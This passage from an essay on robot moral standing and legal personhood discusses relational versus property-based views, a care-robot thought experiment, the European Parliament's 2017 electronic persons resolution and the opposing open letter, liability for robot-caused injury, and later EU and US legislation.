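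Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they never meant to do without attributes, which still matter as they appear to us. They also use Sætra's objection against him, saying that the search for attributes was always relationalism in disguise. This may well be right as psychology. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an experiment by Ladak and colleagues in which 1,163 participants gave an AI more moral consideration if it had a body, helped others, made its own decisions and expressed emotion. The paper takes this as direct support for a relational approach. But the experiment is evidence of what leads people to grant moral standing, and people can be wrong. A manufacturer could give a product all four features to increase sales, which is roughly what Richardson fears.

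The philosopher Stawarska, whom Richardson quotes with approval, offers a more hopeful view of talking to machines. *Primacy of I–you connectedness revisited* (Stawarska, 2019) examines how we use pronouns. Whoever says "I" is addressing a "you", who becomes the "I" when she answers. Stawarska finds the same pattern in thinking and writing, where the addressee may be "living, imagined, or virtual". This suggests that talking to a robot is something like writing to a dead friend, which can mean a great deal to the writer. It doesn't make the robot a partner, because an exchange also needs somebody at the other end who can say "I" and mean it, and a robot such as Pepper can only produce the word.

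Buber supports Richardson's case less than she supposes. The theologian Michael Burdett argues that Buber's tradition has always allowed I-You relations with objects. He thinks addressing some artefacts as "you" would even be a remedy for rampant consumption, so long as it doesn't come between us and other people. Buber himself describes such a relation with a tree in *I and Thou*. Just after the sentence on mutuality that Richardson quotes, he says that our works build us up and that animals educate us. He evidently meant something wider by "mutual" than two parties being attached to each other. Richardson's narrower sense comes from attachment theory, and she has to defend it on that basis.

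### A robot seal in a nursing home

Suppose a woman in a nursing home loves her Paro and treats it as a pet. Only Coeckelbergh discusses a case like this directly, so the other verdicts here are inferences.

Richardson would say that the woman's love is real but that the seal does not return it. She would also worry that the home had bought the seal to save money on carers. She cites a 2012 survey in which 60 per cent of EU citizens wanted to ban robots from caring for children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Bryson would let the woman enjoy the seal as long as nobody encouraged her to think it cared about her. She would also keep a spare seal with the same memory.

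Coeckelbergh thinks we should discuss the woman's relationship with Paro and leave aside the robot's "moral standing". He would want to know how the staff talk about the seal and what the attachment is like for her. Gunkel has observed that writers on care robots concentrate on the welfare and rights of human patients. He would also ask about the seal's welfare and rights, without ruling out an answer in advance.

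All four could agree that the staff shouldn't snatch the seal away, because it would hurt her. They would have more to disagree about after her death. If she had left a dog, the staff would have to find it a home for its own sake, even if nobody there liked it. They could put the seal in a cupboard. If the seal's standing came from her love, it presumably ended when she died, and the staff had been respecting her rather than the seal. Gunkel could answer that the seal might still play a part in other residents' lives, but then its standing would depend on whether anyone chose to use it.

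Sætra uses the robot seal Paro to raise a further problem for the relational approach. A bond may create duties only to the particular Paro that somebody loves, in which case an identical one in the next room has no claim on anyone. If instead every Paro has a claim because people are capable of loving it, then its standing depends on features that all Paros share, and the relational approach no longer differs from the property-based approach it was meant to replace.

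Richardson's distinction between animals and machines gives the right result in this case, but ownership doesn't explain why, because the woman owned the dog too.

### If a machine had experiences

These verdicts assume that the seal feels nothing. If a machine did have experiences, Richardson's comparison with animals would count against her, because the machine would fit her description of animals as beings with lives of their own that people have drawn into property relations.

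She says little about this possibility. In the Buber article she writes that robots "may never" have the experience of feeling like a robot, which is too weak to support "always property". She also writes that robots don't take part in relations as "living and sexed relational beings". She could still say this of a machine that felt pain, since it would not be alive, but she would then have to explain why pain matters less in something that isn't alive.

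Philosophers now disagree openly about whether AI sentience is a serious possibility. Jeff Sebo's *The Moral Circle* (2025) argues for concern about AI welfare because AI systems may be sentient. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh object that Sebo is still looking for an attribute inside the machine. On their account, it is unclear what difference a machine's suffering would make if nobody related to the machine as a sufferer.

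Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, come closer to Richardson. They argue that personhood requires consciousness and that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, given their architecture. They think that even if these systems were conscious, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, and increasingly so as the systems become more like swarms. Their argument is better than Richardson's because it concerns how the machines work rather than who sells them. But engineers could build something with a different architecture, so the argument doesn't justify her "always". And a machine unfit for personhood might still be able to suffer, as a dog can.

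Richardson could still object that the relation wasn't mutual. If a company built a machine that could feel, and made it love whoever bought it, the machine could not refuse, and she could say that such a bond is I-It even if the feeling is sincere. That would be a good reason not to make or sell the machine, which is also Bryson's conclusion, but not a reason to deny protection to one that already existed.

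## The European Parliament's 2017 proposal for electronic persons

On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the European Commission to consider the idea of electronic persons. Members had come to the idea by asking who should compensate the victim when a robot that learns for itself causes damage. Some journalists later described the resolution as a plan to give robots rights.

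### What Parliament asked the Commission to do

The European Parliament can't propose EU legislation, so its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asked the Commission to do so. The resolution did not itself change the law. Paragraph 59 listed six possibilities that the Commission should "explore, analyse and consider". Five concerned compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limited liability for makers and owners who paid into a fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund.

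The sixth option, in paragraph 59(f), was "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run". At least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could then be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also cover robots that make autonomous decisions or deal independently with other people.

Under existing law, a person injured by a robot could claim from someone who should have foreseen and avoided the harm, or from the manufacturer if she proved that a defect in the robot had injured her. The members feared that neither claim would succeed when a robot had learned from its own experience to do something nobody could have predicted. They reasoned that the more autonomous robots become, "the less they can be considered to be simple tools" in other people's hands.

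Parliament reasoned differently in paragraph 56 of the resolution. It insisted that for now a human being must be responsible, and added that a trainer's responsibility should grow with the robot's ability to learn and the length of its training. On that principle, a more autonomous robot means more liability for a human being, whereas paragraph 59(f) would eventually transfer the liability to the robot.

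*Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) described the resolution as part of "plans to grant robots legal status". Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who steered the resolution through Parliament as rapporteur, objected to this kind of description on 13 April 2018. She said that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status (Hansens, *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*). She preferred that liability fall on whoever was best placed to prevent the risk.

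Delvaux was right about the text. The annex setting out what Parliament wanted in the legislation recommends compulsory insurance backed by a fund and doesn't mention electronic persons. But her critics hadn't invented the idea they attacked. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, who also thought the resolution cautious and non-committal, pointed out that no official body had ever given electronic personhood such prominence.

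### The open letter

Delvaux was replying to an open letter that Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, had written to the Commission in March 2018. The reported number of signatories rose over time. Nevejans mentioned more than 100 in *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, when she appealed for others to join. TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018), which dates the letter to 5 April, gives 156. Hansens reported 162 in mid-April, and RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) gives 257 by 8 June.

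The signatories rejected the claim that it would be impossible to prove who was liable for damage caused by a self-learning robot. They thought people believed this because science fiction, among other things, led them to overestimate robots. They also argued that no existing legal status would suit a robot. In the passage Gizmodo quotes, a robot with the status of a human being would hold human rights, including rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, and this would contradict European human rights law. A robot with the status of a company would need people to represent and direct it. In the full text, which appears in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, the signatories also reject the trust as a model, because a human trustee would still have to manage the robot.

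The point about proof is stronger, because the members had speculated about future robots without offering any cases. The argument from existing models is flawed because Parliament had asked whether the law needed a new category "with its own specific features", and ruling out three existing categories doesn't answer that question. James Hughes, a sociologist who thinks future robots may deserve rights, told Gizmodo that the argument from human rights was circular, since its premise is that only humans can have them.

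Delvaux complained that the experts had read only part of her report. That can hardly be true of Nevejans, who had written a study of the draft for the European Parliament in 2016. Not everyone who signed believed that robots could never be persons. One signatory, who wrote for RENFORCE Blog, had attended a seminar at Utrecht University where a speaker doubted that the EU had the power to create such a status. The signatory also asked what it means for a machine to "take decisions", since the same could be said of the Game of Life, a program that follows a few simple rules. This signatory signed because they thought Parliament should have studied robotics more thoroughly before drafting paragraph 59(f).

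There is no known evidence that Richardson signed the letter or commented on the resolution. *Sex Robot Matters* appeared before Parliament voted and doesn't mention electronic persons. Her likely position on them can only be inferred from arguments she made for other purposes.

### An injured pedestrian

Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian and breaks her hip. Her treatment and lost earnings come to €200,000. A faulty sensor caused the accident, and replacing that sensor in every robot of the same model would cost the maker €100,000.

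If the maker is liable, it owes her €200,000, which it will pay directly or through its insurer. It also has a reason to replace the sensors, because one more accident like this would cost twice as much as the repair.

Now suppose that the robot is an electronic person with a fund of €50,000, and that the maker owes nothing beyond what it paid into the fund. The pedestrian sues the robot, wins and collects €50,000. She, her health insurer or the state has to cover the other €150,000. If the robot hits someone else the following week, that person gets nothing. The maker now saves money by not replacing the faulty sensors, since an accident involving another of its robots would cost it at most another €50,000. Darling made this objection to Gizmodo, saying that electronic personhood "sets the wrong incentives for manufacturers".

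Parliament had tried to protect people like this pedestrian. Paragraph 52 asks that, except where only property is damaged, the law never limit what victims can recover merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. A court would therefore have to award her the full €200,000, but she could collect no more than the €50,000 the robot has.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant base much of their case on this difference between what a legal person owes and what anyone can recover from it. They accept that legislators could make robots legal persons, because legal personhood is a useful fiction and nothing about robots rules it out. But they argue that legislators shouldn't, because new legal persons have sometimes lacked the money to meet their obligations, or have had plenty of money but couldn't be held accountable.

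The International Tin Council shows what can happen when a legal person lacks funds. Governments used it to support the price of tin, and in 1985 it ran out of money, leaving banks and metal traders with huge unpaid debts. The House of Lords held in 1989 that the council was a legal person separate from its member states, so the states didn't have to pay. Those creditors had at least chosen to do business with the council and could have asked for guarantees, whereas a pedestrian hit by a robot would have had no such opportunity.

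The case for electronic persons is stronger if the pedestrian can't prove that the robot was defective. The maker might then owe her nothing, so she would be much better off with €50,000 from the robot. The members had this situation in mind. But compulsory insurance, which was also on their list, would pay her without making the robot a person, just as car insurance pays without making the car a person. Legislators could also keep the maker fully liable alongside the robot, but then she would claim from the maker and wouldn't need the robot as a second defendant.

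Bryson, Diamantis and Grant also doubt that anyone could, or should, design a robot to which ordinary legal sanctions would matter. They see little moral benefit to outweigh these problems, because they think we have no obligation to recognise AI systems as legal persons. Since their conclusion depends on weighing problems against benefits, a better-drafted law could weaken it. If every robot's fund were large enough and every maker remained liable, their worry about unpaid victims would mostly disappear.

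On her published arguments, Richardson would object even if the pedestrian were fully compensated, because she would think it a mistake to call the robot a person at all. An electronic person would be a person that one company manufactures and another buys, a literal case of what she calls property relations, where people and things are interchangeable. She would also reject the members' premise that autonomy makes a robot less of a tool, since she thinks machines are always property. She would probably approve of paragraph 3, though, where the members ask for special attention to the emotional attachments that children, elderly people and people with disabilities may form to robots.

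Richardson could draw some support from Roman law, but she doesn't. A Roman master could let his slave run a business with a fund called a *peculium*, and the master's liability for the business's debts was usually limited to the value of the fund. Some legal scholars have proposed a similar "digital peculium" for robots. They are applying a rule about human property to machines, which is what Richardson accuses roboticists of doing with Aristotle's ideas. The rule's origin makes the proposal distasteful to some people, but it doesn't show that the rule would degrade anyone now. The Roman arrangement was wrong because the master owned the human being who held the fund.

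### The comparison with companies

Companies are the hardest case for Richardson. The law calls them persons, and people create, buy and sell them, yet nobody infers that their employees are for sale. People have long traded company shares without turning human beings into property, so the existence of a legal person that can be bought is not enough to do that.

Defenders of electronic personhood rely on this precedent. Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics* describes the status as "purely functional", a way to make robots easier to register, insure and manage. Legal personhood is divisible, so legislators could give a robot only the parts it needs for that purpose. To pay damages for breaking someone's hip, a robot would have to be able to own money and be sued, but it wouldn't need a vote, a salary or a right not to be switched off. This also answers the letter's objection that robots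 would acquire all human rights.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant agree that personhood is divisible. They cite the International Court of Justice, which advised in 1949 that the United Nations was a legal person but not a state, and had only the rights and duties that suited its purposes. They worry that legislators may leave a new legal person's rights and duties vague. In 1930 seven countries agreed to set up the Bank for International Settlements as a company that would also be a person in international law. Some participants doubted that this was possible, so they gave it a Swiss legal status as well, but specified that Swiss law would not govern its most important purposes. Paragraph 59(f) is even vaguer, since it mentions one duty and no rights.

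Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale accept the comparison with companies and use it against robot rights. They argue that corporate rights have mainly weakened workers, consumers and voters, and that robot rights would work the same way. Since a robot can't decide to go to court, its owner would decide for it, and would use the robot's rights to serve the owner's interests.

American history lends this some weight. Companies there began with rights they needed for business, such as making contracts, and have since acquired most of the rights in the Constitution. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the government may not restrict what corporations spend independently on elections. Something similar could begin in Europe with the robot's fund. The first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person", so if a government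 tried to take money from the fund, the owner's lawyers could argue that it was violating the robot's rights. (The protocol also weakens the open letter, because it shows that a legal person can hold a right under the Convention without being human.)

In *Robot as Legal Person*, Avila Negri also criticizes proposals modeled on the corporation. The signatories of the letter thought the model failed because a robot, unlike a company, has no human beings behind it. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale take the more realistic view that a delivery robot has a firm behind it, which would like to limit its liability.

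Firms can already limit their liability for accidents without electronic persons. In 1966 New York's highest court considered the case of a pedestrian hit by a taxi. The man behind the business was said to own ten companies, each with two taxis and only the minimum insurance of $10,000 per taxi. The judges held that dividing the business in this way didn't by itself make him personally liable. A delivery firm could try the same thing by putting each pair of robots in a separate company. Refusing to recognise electronic persons therefore won't guarantee that an injured pedestrian is paid, although recognising them would save the firm the trouble of setting up the companies.

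This argument is stronger than Richardson's suspicion that blurring the line between people and machines suits business, because it holds even if no one is confused about what a human being is. Everyone involved could know that the robot is an appliance, and the pedestrian could still lose €150,000. But the argument concerns who would control the rights. It gives no reason to think that calling a robot a "person" does harm when the law gives the robot only a duty to pay and enough money to do so.

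### What legislators did instead

The Commission never proposed electronic persons. Its AI strategy of 25 April 2018 left them out, and in 2019 its expert group on liability concluded that autonomous systems didn't need legal personality, because existing persons could be held responsible for the harm these systems cause.

Parliament then dropped the idea too. In a resolution on civil liability adopted on 20 October 2020, members said it was unnecessary to give AI systems legal personality, since somebody has nearly always built, deployed or interfered with the system that causes harm. In a resolution on intellectual property the same day, they called legal personality for AI inappropriate and warned that it would reduce incentives for human creators. These practical reasons are much closer to Bryson's than to Richardson's.

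The AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties on the companies and other bodies that provide or use AI systems, and it does not make any AI system a person. The new Product Liability Directive, also adopted in 2024, matters more to the pedestrian. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and courts applying it must consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. This covers much of the gap that worried Parliament in 2017. The directive will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive will continue to govern older ones.

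The EU has left another part of the gap open. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that someone's carelessness with an AI system had harmed them. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it withdrew it later that year. If the robot had no defect but the delivery firm used it carelessly, the pedestrian still depends on the law of the country where she was hurt.

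The American states of Idaho and Utah barred AI personhood in 2022 and 2024, respectively. In Ohio, state representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced House Bill 469 in September 2025. It would deny AI systems legal personhood, stop them from marrying or owning property, and make people responsible for the harm they cause. The ban on owning property would rule out an electronic person with a fund. The bill would also declare AI systems "nonsentient", but legislators can't settle by statute whether a machine feels anything, even though they can decide who may own property.

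Richardson would presumably welcome laws that deny machines personhood and hold people responsible for them. But she would have reason to dislike the wording of Idaho's and Utah's laws, which put AI on the same list as animals, because she has argued that Descartes was wrong to treat animals and machines as equivalent.
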